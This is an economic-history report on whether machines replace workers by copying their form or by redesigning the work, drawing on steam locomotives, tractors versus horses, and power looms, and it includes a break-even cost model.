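# Why general-purpose machines rarely replace specialized ones by imitating their form

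## What it means for a machine to copy what it replaces

Some builders have designed a machine to do work much as the animal, person or older device it replaced had done it. Others have changed the work so that a quite different kind of machine could do it. The toaster is an example of the second approach. A person toasting bread at a fire holds it near the heat, watches how brown it gets and moves it as needed. A toaster holds the bread at a fixed distance from a predictable heat source for a set time. It has no hand and no way to see the bread. *Automated intelligence is not AI* (Grace, 2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, uses this and similar examples to argue that what replaces human thinking often does no thinking.

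How often each way has succeeded is a historical question, but it matters now because companies are building humanoid robots and AI agents (AI models that take a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal) for work that people do. A common view is that such machines rarely succeed by imitation. Tractors, for example, have no legs, and the computers that replaced people who calculated by hand do not write in ledgers. This view is harder to test than to illustrate, partly because "imitation" can mean several things.

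### Five levels of copying

In this report, the performer is whoever or whatever did the work before the machine. Copying means building a machine that does the work the same way the performer did. Redesign means changing the steps, materials, surroundings or product so that the work suits the machine. A machine can copy the performer at any of five levels, but few copy at all five.

- Body and motions: before the modern locomotive, inventors tried to build one with two feet that it raised in turn, like a horse, an attempt that Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, records in a footnote.
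- Tools: a sawing machine drives the same kind of blade that a sawyer pulled by hand.
- Sequence of steps: a nineteenth-century envelope machine folded the paper, gummed it, turned the flap and embossed it, as four workers had done one after another.
- Job: a "drop-in worker" is an AI system or robot that its makers intend to take over a person's job without any change to the work around it.
- Product: a rabbit-shaped mould yields the chocolate rabbit that a carver would have cut with a knife.

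Whether a machine imitates what it replaces therefore depends on the level of comparison. A power loom copies the handloom but not the weaver's body. The envelope machine kept the steps that four people had performed but replaced their separate jobs with a single machine. The toaster copies only the product of toasting by hand.

Marx thought that machines normally copied hand tools. He wrote that the working part of a machine is usually the craftsman's own tool fitted into a mechanism, and he called the power loom "a more or less altered mechanical edition of the old handicraft tool". But a machine is not limited to a worker's two hands and two feet, and a stocking loom works thousands of needles at once. Although his examples come largely from textiles, they disprove any claim that successful machines owe nothing to the form of what they replaced. He also thought the resemblance faded with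 time, because engineers settled a machine's form on mechanical principles only after mechanics had advanced and they had gained practical experience.

The economist Daniel Susskind tells a similar story about AI in *Economics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He describes most early researchers as "purists", who tried to copy human anatomy, human reasoning or the rules that people followed. "Pragmatists" had machines do tasks that people do with intelligence, but by other means. He places the turning point in 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue calculated 330 million moves a second, while Kasparov, on Susskind's figures, could consider at most 110 in a turn. Deep Blue's designers changed the steps for choosing a move, but the product was still ordinary chess, played under ordinary rules.

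Susskind blames the purist assumption for a run of bad forecasts. Leading economists thought driving, medical diagnosis and identifying a bird at a glimpse would be hard to automate, because they assumed a machine would have to reason as people do. The criticism is fair, but Deep Blue proves only that a machine can beat a human at chess without copying human reasoning. Copying might still work better for other tasks.

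### Steps, jobs and displacement

Work comes in units of different sizes, and a machine can copy one unit while breaking up another. A step is the smallest unit, a task is a group of steps done together, and a job is the set of tasks given to one worker. These definitions follow *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), an economic model of how firms divide work between people and AI. The International Labour Organization similarly defines a job as a set of tasks and duties that one person performs for an employer or in self-employment (reproduced by Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training).

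Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist whose job has five steps: defining a business question, fetching data, building the analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. Without AI, each step is a separate task. If AI fetches the data, runs the analysis and drafts the report, and the data scientist checks only the draft, the job shrinks to three tasks. The new workflow copies the original five steps in the same order but changes what the data scientist does all day.

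Displacement is a fall in the employment or use of whoever or whatever did the work before, because a machine now does it. It is narrower than automation, which Restrepo (2025) and co-authors define as enabling capital to perform tasks previously allocated to labour. Their economic survey lists other effects of new technology, such as making workers more productive at their existing tasks or creating new tasks. A machine can thus take over a task while the number of people in the occupation holds steady or grows.

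Displacement also covers cases that some people would not call automation. A LessWrong commenter on Grace's essay *Automated intelligence is not AI* objected that a toaster replaces the mental work of toasting without automating it. A machine that automated the work would have to decide where to hold the bread, when to turn it and when to stop. The commenter added that technology mostly makes human mental work unnecessary, usually by engineering the surroundings. This useful distinction is close to the one between copying and redesign, but both kinds of machine displace the person who used to toast bread over the fire.

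A general-purpose machine, such as an engine, an electric motor, a computer or an AI model, has many different uses. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, distinguishes the number of uses (scope) from the number of users (scale), and argues that research on how technologies spread has mostly measured scale and neglected scope. A machine can have many uses without copying what it replaces. According to Marx, James Watt's 1784 patent described the steam engine as an agent for mechanical industry in general, and the engine did not resemble the people, animals or waterwheels whose work it took over. Some of the specialized machines it drove did copy the form of what they replaced.

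### Flexible intelligence and inflexible devices

Grace argues that people first meet a new problem by thinking, because human intelligence is useful for nearly everything and they already have it available. Someone must invent and build a device that fits the problem exactly. If the problem keeps coming back, that one-off effort can be worthwhile even though people can already do the work themselves, because the device frees their thinking for something else.

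The choice of what replaces human attention also depends on relative prices. Grace points out that a household could always have made toast without watching it, by leaving many slices at different distances from the fire and eating whichever came out well. That plan saves attention but wastes bread, and early households had plenty of attention and not much bread. People replacing attention look for something that is cheap at the time, such as metal. Her juice dispenser example shows how altering the surroundings can also help. A person pouring juice has to recognize a glass and watch it. The dispenser has a button that a glass can press only when it is under the spout, so the machine doesn't need to recognize anything.

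Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that someone's mental labour went into the rabbit mould, which saves others from repeating it. Much of the work of setting up an inflexible device is thinking done in advance.

Another commenter argued that a system that must handle a wide enough range of tasks gains more from understanding than from a store of fixed responses, so very capable AI will probably have some flexible intelligence of its own. This points to a limit of Grace's argument, which is about one problem that recurs in much the same form and gives little guidance for work that differs every day. Her examples don't show how common such work is, because she chose them to make a point and they include no prices.

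Factories face the same choice. Martinich (1998), in *Production Systems and Operations Management*, contrasts a large bread producer, whose specialized equipment is very efficient but inflexible, with a small bakery that uses general-purpose equipment. Both sell bread, and the main difference between them is volume, which can be expressed in a formula.

### A break-even rule

Let copying cost F1 to set up and c1 for each unit of output, and let redesign cost F2 to set up and c2 for each unit. Making Q units then costs F1 + c1Q by copying and F2 + c2Q by redesign. Suppose that redesign is dearer to set up and cheaper to run, so that F2 is larger than F1 and c2 is smaller than c1. The two totals are equal at

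Q* = (F2 − F1) / (c1 − c2)

Q* is the extra set-up cost of redesign divided by what redesign saves on each unit. Copying is cheaper below Q*, and redesign is cheaper above it.

In an invented example, copying costs 10,000 to set up and 5 per unit, while redesign costs 100,000 to set up and 2 per unit. Redesign costs 90,000 more to set up but saves 3 per unit, so the break-even volume, Q*, is 30,000 units.

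| Units made | Total cost by copying | Total cost by redesign |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| 30,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 100,000 | 510,000 | 300,000 |

Continuing to do the work by hand is a third option, and its cost affects whether copying is ever the cheapest. If hand work needs no set-up and costs 8 per unit, it is cheapest up to about 3,300 units, copying is cheapest from there to 30,000, and redesign is cheapest above that. If hand work costs only 5.20 per unit, copying is never cheapest, because it becomes cheaper than hand work only above 50,000 units, while redesign does so above 31,250. A trade can therefore go straight from hand work to redesign as its output grows.

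Copying is also not always cheaper to set up. A machine that reproduces a body or a whole job may be very expensive to develop. If development costs 1,000,000 and is spread over 100 uses, each use carries 10,000, the figure in the example. Spread over five uses, it is 200,000 each, which is more than the redesign costs, so copying costs more at every volume. Spreading the development cost over many uses is the best economic case for a general-purpose copy, and it depends on how many uses the machine really serves.

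Economic historians have argued for decades over a real threshold of this kind, for the mechanical reaper, which harvests grain. The reaper replaced hand labour rather than competing with a copying machine, but the arithmetic is the same. In the 1960s Paul David argued, as the Richmond Fed recounts, that most American farms before the mid-1850s were too small for a reaper to be practical. Farms then grew, and the threshold fell because labour became more expensive relative to machines. (In the invented example, raising c1 from 5 to 6 lowers Q* from 30,000 to 22,500.) Alan Olmstead replied in the 1970s that farmers often owned reapers jointly or hired out their services, and that the machines kept improving. In *Beyond the Threshold*, Olmstead and Rhode (1995) later found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early buyers. The threshold fits this evidence only if Q counts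 the output of everyone who shares a machine, and sharing depends on local markets and cooperation, which cost figures for a single farm don't include.

The rule also depends on knowing Q. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 10,000 or 60,000 units. The average, 35,000, is above the threshold, so an owner following the rule would redesign, at an expected cost of 170,000. But the owner could instead copy first, make 10,000 units, and redesign only if demand continues. That plan costs 60,000 if demand is 10,000 units and 260,000 if it is 60,000, or 160,000 on average, so copying first can be sensible even for someone who expects to redesign in the end.

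Costs also change. Charles Babbage, the mathematician and designer of calculating machines, estimated that the first example of a new machine costs about five times as much as the second, a figure Marx quotes. If both set-up costs in the example fell to a fifth, the threshold would drop to 6,000 units. Babbage also described frames for making patent net that cost £1,200 and sold for £60 a few years later, because better ones had appeared. A buyer who expects such a drop in price has a reason to wait, or to choose whichever machine costs less to abandon.

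Finally, the rule ignores how a piece of work affects the steps around it. A new machine may need its materials in another form or deliver its output at another pace, so the people before and after it must change what they do. If that rearrangement costs 30,000, the break-even point in the example rises from 30,000 units to 40,000. Copies that fit the existing surroundings avoid this cost. The connection between neighbouring steps can also favour the machine. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, a person checks only the last output in an unbroken run of AI steps, so handing a middle step back to a person adds another check. A firm may then leave that step to AI even though a person would do it better in isolation. Their data are consistent with this, as AI is more likely to carry out a step in workflows where it also carries out the steps on either side.

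## Horses, tractors and motor vehicles

Horses were used for an unusually wide range of work. In the nineteenth century they ploughed, hauled coal, pulled coaches and carried riders, so anyone who wanted an engine to do such work could copy the horse. A few inventors did, though they copied quite different features of it. William Brunton built a locomotive that walked, General Motors sold a tractor that farmers could drive with reins, and Uriah Smith patented a car body with a horse's head on the front.

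### Machines modelled on the horse

William Brunton, a British engineer, patented his "steam horse" in 1813 and built it at the Butterley ironworks in Derbyshire. Its wheels ran on rails but only carried its weight, while two jointed legs at the back pushed it along. In an 1850 letter, reprinted in Grace's Guide's *William Brunton*, he compared the action to "a man pushing a weight forward". Each foot resembled two horseshoes joined at their open ends, with cross-bars to stop it slipping. The machine moved at about two and a half miles an hour and pulled as hard as four horses. It worked through the winter of 1814 at Newbottle Colliery in County Durham, taking a load up a slope of 1 in 36.

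Many engineers believed that an engine's wheels would slip on the rails, and the legs were meant to solve this problem. William Hedley, who ran Wylam Colliery in Northumberland, recalled that practical men expected an engine on a level road to pull no more than its own weight for this reason. His account, quoted in The Hopkin Thomas Project's *William Hedley*, lists the remedies that others proposed, including roughened wheels, a toothed rail, a chain and Brunton's "movable legs". Hedley tested the belief by having men at Wylam work the wheels of a carriage by hand to find how much it could pull before the wheels slipped. On clean, level rails, plain wheels gripped well enough to draw a train of wagons.

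That finding removed most of the reason for legs, although Newbottle's slope was a harder case than level track. The legs on Brunton's machine also tended to lift it off the rails, so he chained the first wagon to it at an angle that held it down. The machine exploded on 31 July 1815, after it received a new boiler, and nobody repaired it. The Science Museum Group's *Brunton, William 1777* attributes the explosion to the driver's carelessness, and Brunton's obituary gives the death toll as thirteen. The explosion is poor evidence against legs, because a boiler could also burst on a wheeled engine. Engineers had a better reason to drop legs, since wheels could push the engine as well as carry it.

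A century later General Motors copied a different aspect of the horse, the way a farmer drove it. Its Samson Model D "Iron Horse", announced in January 1919 at $450, had four driven wheels and a Chevrolet engine. According to Farm Collector's *Samson Tractor Was GM's Response to Fordson*, a farmer could attach reins to the steering levers and drive from the seat of the implement behind, as with a team of horses. Unlike most tractors of the time, it also had enough clearance to work in growing corn, according to Farm Collector's *Let's Talk Rusty Iron Birth of the Iron Horse*.

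The reins made economic sense because horse-drawn implements had the seat and controls on the implement itself, and the driver's weight helped some of them work. A farmer who bought an ordinary tractor had to adapt the old implements to be worked from the tractor seat or buy new ones. Just Car Guy's *The line drive tractor thanks Steve* (2020), an enthusiast's blog post, explains that a team could follow a furrow or a road with only occasional correction, while a tractor driver had to pull on the reins constantly. The reins that General Motors copied had been easy to use with horses because the horses did much of the steering.

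It is unclear how many Iron Horses the company built. Farm Collector says thousands, while Farm Show's *Antique Tractor Drives Like A Horse* gives 757. General Motors liquidated the Samson company after substantial losses, according to The Henry Ford's museum record *Samson Model M Tractor, circa 1920*. The reins did not necessarily cause those losses. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, count 186 firms making tractors in 1921, about two-thirds of which had left the business by 1924. Ford had cut the price of its tractor from $625 to $395 in January 1922, during a farming slump.

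Two other pieces of evidence do count against the reins. Farm Collector reports that the company's conventional tractor, the Samson Model M, sold well and made small profits, while its Iron Horse lost money in the same market. Other makers also tried reins. Classic Tractors TV's *1920 LaCrosse Model M* describes the idea as impractical and sometimes dangerous, and says that manufacturers recalled some of these machines. Both sources are collectors' accounts without sales figures.

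In April 1899, when streets were still full of horses, Smith received a US design patent for a vehicle body with a lifelike horse's head. ClickOnDetroit's *Rediscovering one of the worst vehicles of all time* traced the patent and an old magazine notice explaining its purpose. According to the notice, real horses would take the car for another horse and not bolt before it had passed. There is no record that anyone built the car. The head had no part in moving it, so the design is not evidence about whether an engine should work as a horse does.

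### Railways and the demand for horses

Locomotives with plain wheels replaced horses in some work but created more work for them elsewhere. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on what horses suggest about the future of human work, gives figures for Britain. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833, after the railway had opened, only one did. A coach owner predicted "annihilation" in 1831, which was about right for coaches competing directly with a railway. Yet horse employment in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, a figure the essay takes from the historian F. M. L. Thompson.

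Trains ran only from station to station, so horses still carried passengers and goods to the line and away from it at the other end. Economists would call horses and railways complements, because more use of one raised demand for the other, even though they were substitutes over the long distance between stations.

Suppose a load that used to travel 40 miles by road now travels by rail, with two miles of horse haulage at each end. Each load needs 4 miles of horse work instead of 40, so traffic must grow tenfold to keep horses on that route as busy as they were. On eighteenth-century canals, a horse could pull about 50 times as much as in a cart, so cargo had to grow about fiftyfold to keep the same number of horses at work. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* says it is hard to tell whether traffic on the canal routes grew that much. Total demand for horses in England still held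 up or rose.

The quadrupling cannot all be attributed to railways, because Britain's population, towns and trade also grew over those fifty years. Horses per head of population fell in England as people moved to the towns, though they kept rising in the less urban United States until 1900. Still, the figures show that a machine with a narrow range of uses could eliminate one job for horses without reducing the number of horses in the trade.

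Unlike trains, motor vehicles could go to the door, so they could take over the short trips too. In the United States, according to estimates that Olmstead and Rhode report, the number of horses off the farm fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. The cropland needed to feed horses and mules off the farm shrank from 14 million acres in 1915 to 2 million in 1930. The decline came later on farms. Farm horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, and those old enough to work peaked at 20.7 million in 1923. By 1960 fewer than 3 million of all ages remained. A 1999 survey counted 5.3 million horses, nearly all of them for recreation.

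### The tractor before and after the Farmall

A tractor pulls and powers the implements that plough, plant, cultivate and harvest. The first ones, from about 1870, were little more than steam engines on wheels. They could plough and drive a threshing machine through a belt, but they were heavy, expensive and liable to explode. Gross, whose distinction between scale and scope comes from this case, dates the start of the tractor era to the late 1910s. In 1917 Ford introduced the Fordson, a small, cheap machine that made up about three-quarters of US tractor sales by the early 1920s.

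The Fordson suited wheat much better than corn. Wheat farmers plough and sow, then mostly leave the field alone until harvest. Corn grows in rows, and farmers of the time had to go in among the young plants to cultivate, breaking up the soil and killing weeds. The Fordson would have crushed the crop because it sat too low and, like other early models, its wheels could not be adjusted to the spacing of the rows. A corn farmer could plough with a Fordson but still needed a team of horses for cultivating, and someone who had to feed horses anyway had less reason to buy a tractor. Gross quotes a 1922 observer who estimated that only about 6 percent of farms in six Corn Belt states had a tractor.

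International Harvester, a maker of farm equipment, began work on a tractor for both kinds of crop in 1919. Progress was slow and costly. Executives voted to stop the money in 1921, and only the company's president kept the project alive. The result was the Farmall, which the company built as a batch of 214 prototypes in 1924 and put on general sale in 1925. It stood high off the ground, and a farmer could adjust the distance between its wheels to fit the rows. By 1928 it was outselling the Fordson. John Deere and Allis-Chalmers followed with general-purpose tractors of their own in 1928 and 1930. (In this context "general-purpose" means useful for most field work and most crops, a much narrower scope than that of an engine or a computer.)

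The Farmall looked and moved nothing like a horse. But it kept the farmer's sequence of steps, and its designers had to make it able to move through a growing crop without ruining it, which horses could do and the Fordson could not. The more successful tractor was also the closer substitute for a horse in these respects. This counts against any simple version of the claim that machines succeed by departing from what they replace.

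Gross used serial numbers to count the tractors made by the four largest manufacturers, which together built about 80 percent of tractors. Fixed-tread models made up 96 percent of their output from 1917 to 1928, and general-purpose models more than 85 percent from 1933 to 1940. Olmstead and Rhode show a slower change, with general-purpose tractors at 38 percent of sales within the United States in 1935 and 85 percent in 1940. The difference between four firms' production and domestic sales does not obviously explain so wide a gap in the mid-1930s. The two series roughly agree by 1940, but the date when most new tractors could work in corn remains uncertain by several years.

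If early tractors were useless for cultivating corn, wheat counties should have bought them first and corn counties should have caught up once the Farmall and its rivals were available. Gross tested this on about a thousand counties in twelve Midwestern states, using the farm censuses of 1925, 1930 and 1940. The outcome is diffusion, the percentage of a county's farms with a tractor. Reduced to its core, the comparison for each period is

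change in diffusion = a + b₁ × (percentage of farmland in wheat) + b₂ × (percentage of farmland in corn)

where both crop percentages are from 1925, before the Farmall could have influenced what farmers planted. Because the equation is about changes, any lasting difference between counties, such as better soil, drops out.

From 1925 to 1930, b₁ was about 0.4 and b₂ about zero. Diffusion would thus have risen 16 percentage points more in a county with 50 percent of its land in wheat than in a county with 10 percent in wheat and the same amount of corn. From 1930 to 1940, diffusion instead rose more in counties with more corn, but not in those with more wheat. By 1940, wheat and corn counties had nearly the same level of diffusion.

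The Depression, the Dust Bowl and the spread of hybrid corn also affected Midwestern farming in those years, so Gross controlled for farm size, the number of horses and mules, spending on labour, mortgage debt, interest rates, climate and federal relief. Tractors still spread first in wheat counties and then in corn counties. The 1940 census allows a more direct check because it recorded the age of each farm's newest tractor. Among farms with tractors, those in wheat counties were much more likely to have one from before 1930, and those in corn counties were much more likely to have one from after 1935. Most corn farmers do not seem to have bought tractors to pull the new mechanical corn harvesters. In Iowa, 55.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1940, but at most 10.3 percent had such a harvester.

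Gross also estimated the effect of the delay. If tractor diffusion had risen with corn as fast as it did with wheat, 25.7 percent more Midwestern farms would have had tractors in 1930, a gain of about 6.6 percentage points on a base of 25.6 percent. The extra tractors would have saved about 111 million hours of work that year, equal to about a tenth of the region's hired farm labour. By 1940 the gain would have been close to zero, because corn counties caught up anyway.

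Gross writes that early tractors could not replace horses on corn farms "at any price", but also reports that 29.4 percent of farms in Iowa, in the heart of the Corn Belt, already had a tractor in 1930, which was above the Midwestern average. Some of these tractors were probably Farmalls, which had been on sale for five years, but many corn farmers must have bought a fixed-tread tractor for ploughing and kept horses for the rest of the work, since its design prevented it from replacing the whole team.

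Gross offers a model of why the more useful machine came second. In it, a tractor's quality for crop *a* is the sum of z_g, which is useful for every crop, and z_a, which is useful only for crop *a*. Diffusion among growers of a crop rises with this sum, so improving z_a for wheat attracts only wheat farmers, while improving z_g attracts growers of every crop. A manufacturer with a limited research budget will first develop the most profitable feature, which will be a specialized one if a single use has strong demand and easy engineering, as ploughing and wheat did. Improving z_g also makes implements more valuable, so some of the profits go to the firms that make them. The manufacturer therefore spends less on general usefulness than would be best for farming as a whole. International Harvester's near-cancellation of its project and Ford's apparent lack of one fit this account, though two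 companies' decisions are thin evidence for a general rule.

### What changed around the tractor

High clearance and adjustable wheels let tractors work in growing corn. Replacing horses in the rest of their work took another fifteen years of changes to tractors, implements and farms.

Many horse-drawn implements drew their power from their own wheels as they rolled. The Farmall had a power take-off, a shaft that carries power from the engine directly to the implement, so the implement's working parts no longer depended on its wheels' grip on the soil. In 1927 Deere added a power lift, which spared the driver the tiring job of raising the implement at each turn. The three-point hitch, which Harry Ferguson developed and Ford introduced on its tractors in 1938, replaced the simple drawbar for attaching implements. Agricultural engineers told Olmstead and Rhode that it revolutionized the towing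 of implements.

Rubber tyres helped tractors replace horses. Allis-Chalmers put them on new tractors in 1932, and within six years 95 percent of new American tractors had them. They reduced vibration, which made the machine last longer, and in some uses they raised pulling efficiency by as much as half. They also made it practical to haul loads by road, which had been horses' work, and to work fields some distance apart. Good air filters helped too. Roy Bainer, an agricultural engineer who had been an early tractor owner, remembered that without them an engine lost power and needed its valves repaired within a year.

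Implement makers responded with larger and stronger equipment and with machines for new tasks. Corn harvesters went into production in 1930. International Harvester began work on a cotton picker right after the Farmall, but picking cotton was a harder problem, and pickers reached the market only in 1942. The tractor and its implements were worth more together than separately, as are the steps in an office or a factory, so a comparison of a tractor and a team of horses on ploughing alone would have missed this added value.

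In Illinois in 1916, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had also taken on more land, an average of 120 acres. In the Dakotas, 44 percent of buyers had added land, an average of 139 acres. It is therefore hard to tell whether farmers bought tractors because their farms were large or expanded because they had tractors. Olmstead and Rhode estimated both effects at once from state data for 1920 to 1959. A 10 percent increase in cropland per farm raised the odds of owning a tractor by about 8 percent, and a 10 percent increase in those odds raised cropland per farm by about 2.4 percent. Each affected the other, but growth in farm size explains only about 8 percent of the tractor's spread.

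A farmer with little land could instead pay a neighbour or a contractor to do the ploughing with a tractor. In studies from 1915 to 1922, at least 40 percent of tractors did some work for hire. A break-even acreage calculated for a single farm is therefore a poor guide to who could benefit, as it was with the reaper. There was also no single break-even acreage, because farmers chose among tractors and teams of several sizes, and often used a tractor for some tasks and a team for others.

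One of the largest effects of replacing horses with engines was to free the land that had fed them, since the engines' fuel came from outside the farm. A mature farm horse needed the crop from about three acres a year. At the peak in 1915, American horses and mules, on and off farms, consumed the produce of 93 million acres of cropland, and by 1960 they consumed that of 5 million. About 80 million acres of pasture had also fed farm horses and mules around 1910, and most of it was later used for cattle. Makers of walking locomotives and rein-driven tractors did not have to consider this effect. Farmers now bought the power they had once grown, although tractors, fuel and repairs made up only about 6 percent of farm production and living expenses in 1955.

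Tractors displaced farm workers as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that by 1960 the tractor was saving at least 3.44 billion hours of labour a year, equivalent to about 1.7 million workers, or 27 percent of the decline in farm employment since 1910. Much of the saving came from having fewer draft animals to care for. Farms spent 760 million fewer hours on this work in 1944 than around 1920, compared with 940 million fewer on field work. Estimates for the years after 1944 are less certain, because tractors and new harvesting machines spread together and dividing the savings between them depends on assumptions.

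### Why the change took forty years

For decades, many farms kept both a tractor and horses. The figures below come from Olmstead and Rhode. The last column shows the tractor's share of all pulling power on farms, including that of horses and mules.

| Year | Farms with a tractor (%) | Farms with horses or mules (%) | Tractors' share of pulling power (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6 | about 93 | 10.8 |
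| 1930 | 13.5 | 79.9 | 40.0 |
| 1940 | 23.1 | 71.5 | 64.8 |
| 1950 | 46.9 | 54.0 | 87.7 |
| 1959–60 | 72.3 | 30.6 | 96.6 |

In 1940, fewer than a quarter of farms owned a tractor, but tractors supplied nearly two-thirds of the power on farms. Four-fifths of the farms with tractors still kept horses or mules. International Harvester had told farmers in a 1915 sales booklet that some horses would always be needed for "the light jobs", and that still looked reasonable in 1940.

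Horses eventually lost even the jobs at which they had a relative advantage. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives a simple example. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or move 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse is relatively better at ploughing, because it gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs and the tractor gives up 10. If a farmer has 3 acres to plough and the horse does one of them, the tractor has time for 30 ton-miles of haulage. If the tractor ploughs all three, it has time for 20. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles a day, and once hauling 10 ton-miles earns less than the horse's daily upkeep, the farmer is better off without it, despite its relative advantage at ploughing.

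Economists disagree about whether farmers were slow to adopt tractors. Earlier research blamed small farms or scarce credit for the delay. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Manuelli and Seshadri argued that farmers adopted tractors about as fast as they should have, given how good tractors were and what labour cost.

Their model has no obstacles in it at all. Farmers can rent any input for a year, including fractions of a tractor, and they choose the mix that yields most profit. What matters is then the yearly cost of each input. For a horse, the cost of holding it for a year is

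q = p₀ − (1 − δ)p₁ / (1 + r)

where p₀ is its price now, p₁ the price of a similar horse next year, δ the share of its working value that it loses over the year and r the interest rate. Take a $100 horse that loses a tenth of its value each year, with interest at 5 percent. If prices hold steady, holding it costs about $14. If horse prices are about to fall to $90, it costs about $23. Tractors work the same way, so an owner who expects better or cheaper tractors next year faces a higher cost of holding one now. Feed, fuel and repairs come on top.

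Farming with horses also takes a lot of labour, and the estimates imply that farms could replace labour with tractors more easily than with horses. When wages rise, horses become the more expensive way to farm even if the prices of horses and feed stay the same. Real farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, halved by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Tractors spread fastest after 1940.

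To measure tractor quality, Manuelli and Seshadri used the prices and features of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955 to estimate what each feature was worth. The average price of a tractor barely changed after 1920, but its quality more than doubled on their index. When they put the actual prices, wages and interest rates into their model, its predictions closely matched the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960. Holding wages at their 1910 level cut the predicted number by about 30 percent in the late 1950s. Holding quality at its 1910 level made the prediction far too low, especially after 1940.

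This is good evidence that slow adoption need not mean that farmers were poor, ignorant or stubborn, but it is weaker evidence that nothing held them back. The economists chose several of the model's parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, so only the years in between test the model. After 1940, horses disappear faster in the model than they did in reality. The model also takes improvements in quality as given, while Gross wants to explain why those improvements came late. Finally, it assumes that a tractor is equally useful everywhere. Gross objects that in the 1920s a tractor's usefulness differed as much between a wheat farm and a corn farm as between one decade and the next, and the county figures support this.

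Olmstead and Rhode emphasize the horses more. Tractors competed with an existing stock of animals whose price could fall. As tractors spread, horses became cheaper, and by 1925 their real price was less than half what it had been in 1915. Feed became cheaper too, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. Each tractor therefore made the remaining horses a better bargain for a while, sometimes in distant regions. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had already halved since 1920. Caterpillar's dealers in California took horses in part-exchange and shipped them to the South to keep them off the local market.

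Manuelli and Seshadri reject this explanation. When they held horse prices at the 1910 level, their model predicted almost the same number of tractors, because the purchase price is a small part of what a horse costs to use. This is a serious objection to the argument about purchase prices. But their experiment did not also fix the price of feed, which is the larger expense and the other half of Olmstead and Rhode's claim. A national model is also poorly suited to detecting an effect that was strongest in one region. Cheap horses probably delayed the tractor more in the South than in the country as a whole.

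The two accounts are closer on quality than the dispute suggests. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that the falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages explains about 22 percent of the tractor's spread. Most of the rest comes from changes over time that they could not measure separately, and they think better design was an important one.

Their most original evidence comes from horse breeders. They compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising one, a ratio they were tempted to call "Dobbin's q" after Tobin's q, the ratio of an asset's market price to its replacement cost. If a grown horse sells for $90 and costs $100 to raise, breeding it loses money. When the ratio fell permanently by 10 percent, the number of colts per horse fell by about 7 to 9 percent. Breeders reacted quickly, and by the mid-1920s six important breeding states typically had less than a third as many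 registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, for breeding mules) as ten years before. Existing horses went on working, so the average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935.

The shift from horses to tractors appears earlier when measured by new investment than when measured by the number of animals on farms. By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new power that farmers were adding, and their share recovered only briefly, at the bottom of the Depression. Yet most American farms still had horses or mules in 1950.

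## Hand weavers and power looms

The power loom, perhaps the most familiar example of a machine displacing skilled workers, was largely a copy of the handloom. It kept the main parts and repeated the hand weaver's movements in the same order. Mill owners made much bigger changes to the work around it: who prepared the thread, where people wove and how many looms each person minded.

### The steps of weaving

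Woven cloth has two sets of threads at right angles. The warp threads run lengthways, stretched between two rollers called beams, and the weaver passes the weft thread across them, over some and under others. A weaver on a plain handloom repeated a short cycle.

- Opening the warp: the weaver pressed a treadle, which moved the heddles, loops that hold the warp threads. Some threads rose and others fell, leaving a gap.
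- Passing the shuttle: the weaver threw a shuttle holding a bobbin of weft through the gap, from one hand to the other.
- Beating up: the weaver swung a hanging frame, the lathe, whose comb-like reed pressed the new thread against the finished cloth.
- Winding on: from time to time the weaver wound finished cloth onto one beam and let fresh warp off the other.

Between cycles, hand weavers also mended broken threads, put full bobbins in the shuttle and reset the temples, which kept the cloth at its full width. They dressed the warp too, coating it with starch to strengthen it.

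Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, worked out when American mills mechanized each part of this work for coarse cotton cloth.

| Part of the work | Device that took it over | Date in American mills |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the warp, passing the shuttle, beating up, winding on | First power looms | 1814 |
| Keeping the cloth at full width | Self-acting temple | 1825 |
| Adjusting the tension of the warp | Automatic let-off | from 1835 |
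| Noticing that the weft had broken or run out | Weft fork | 1870s |
| Replacing an empty bobbin | Northrop loom | from 1895 |

Power looms mechanized the regular weaving cycle first, and all at once. Mechanizing the irregular work around it took the rest of the century, and even then weavers still mended broken threads by hand.

### Cartwright's two looms

Edmund Cartwright was a clergyman and poet with no experience of machinery. In the summer of 1784, at Matlock in Derbyshire, he met some men from Manchester who expected the new spinning machines to produce more cotton than weavers could ever weave. Cartwright said that someone should then invent a weaving mill, and they told him it was impossible. He answered that an automaton had lately played chess in London, and that weaving could hardly be more difficult. (A person hidden inside the automaton was choosing the moves.)

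Guest, in *The Steam Loom*, an 1823 account of the cotton trade, quotes Cartwright's description of how he built his loom. Cartwright had never seen anyone weave, but he reasoned that plain weaving needed only three movements, one after another, and hired a carpenter and a smith to build a machine that made them. The warp stood upright. The reed fell with the force of at least half a hundredweight, about 25 kilograms, and Cartwright joked that the springs that drove the shuttle could have launched a rocket. Two strong men could work the loom only slowly and for a short time. It produced a piece of cloth, and Cartwright patented the loom in April 1785.

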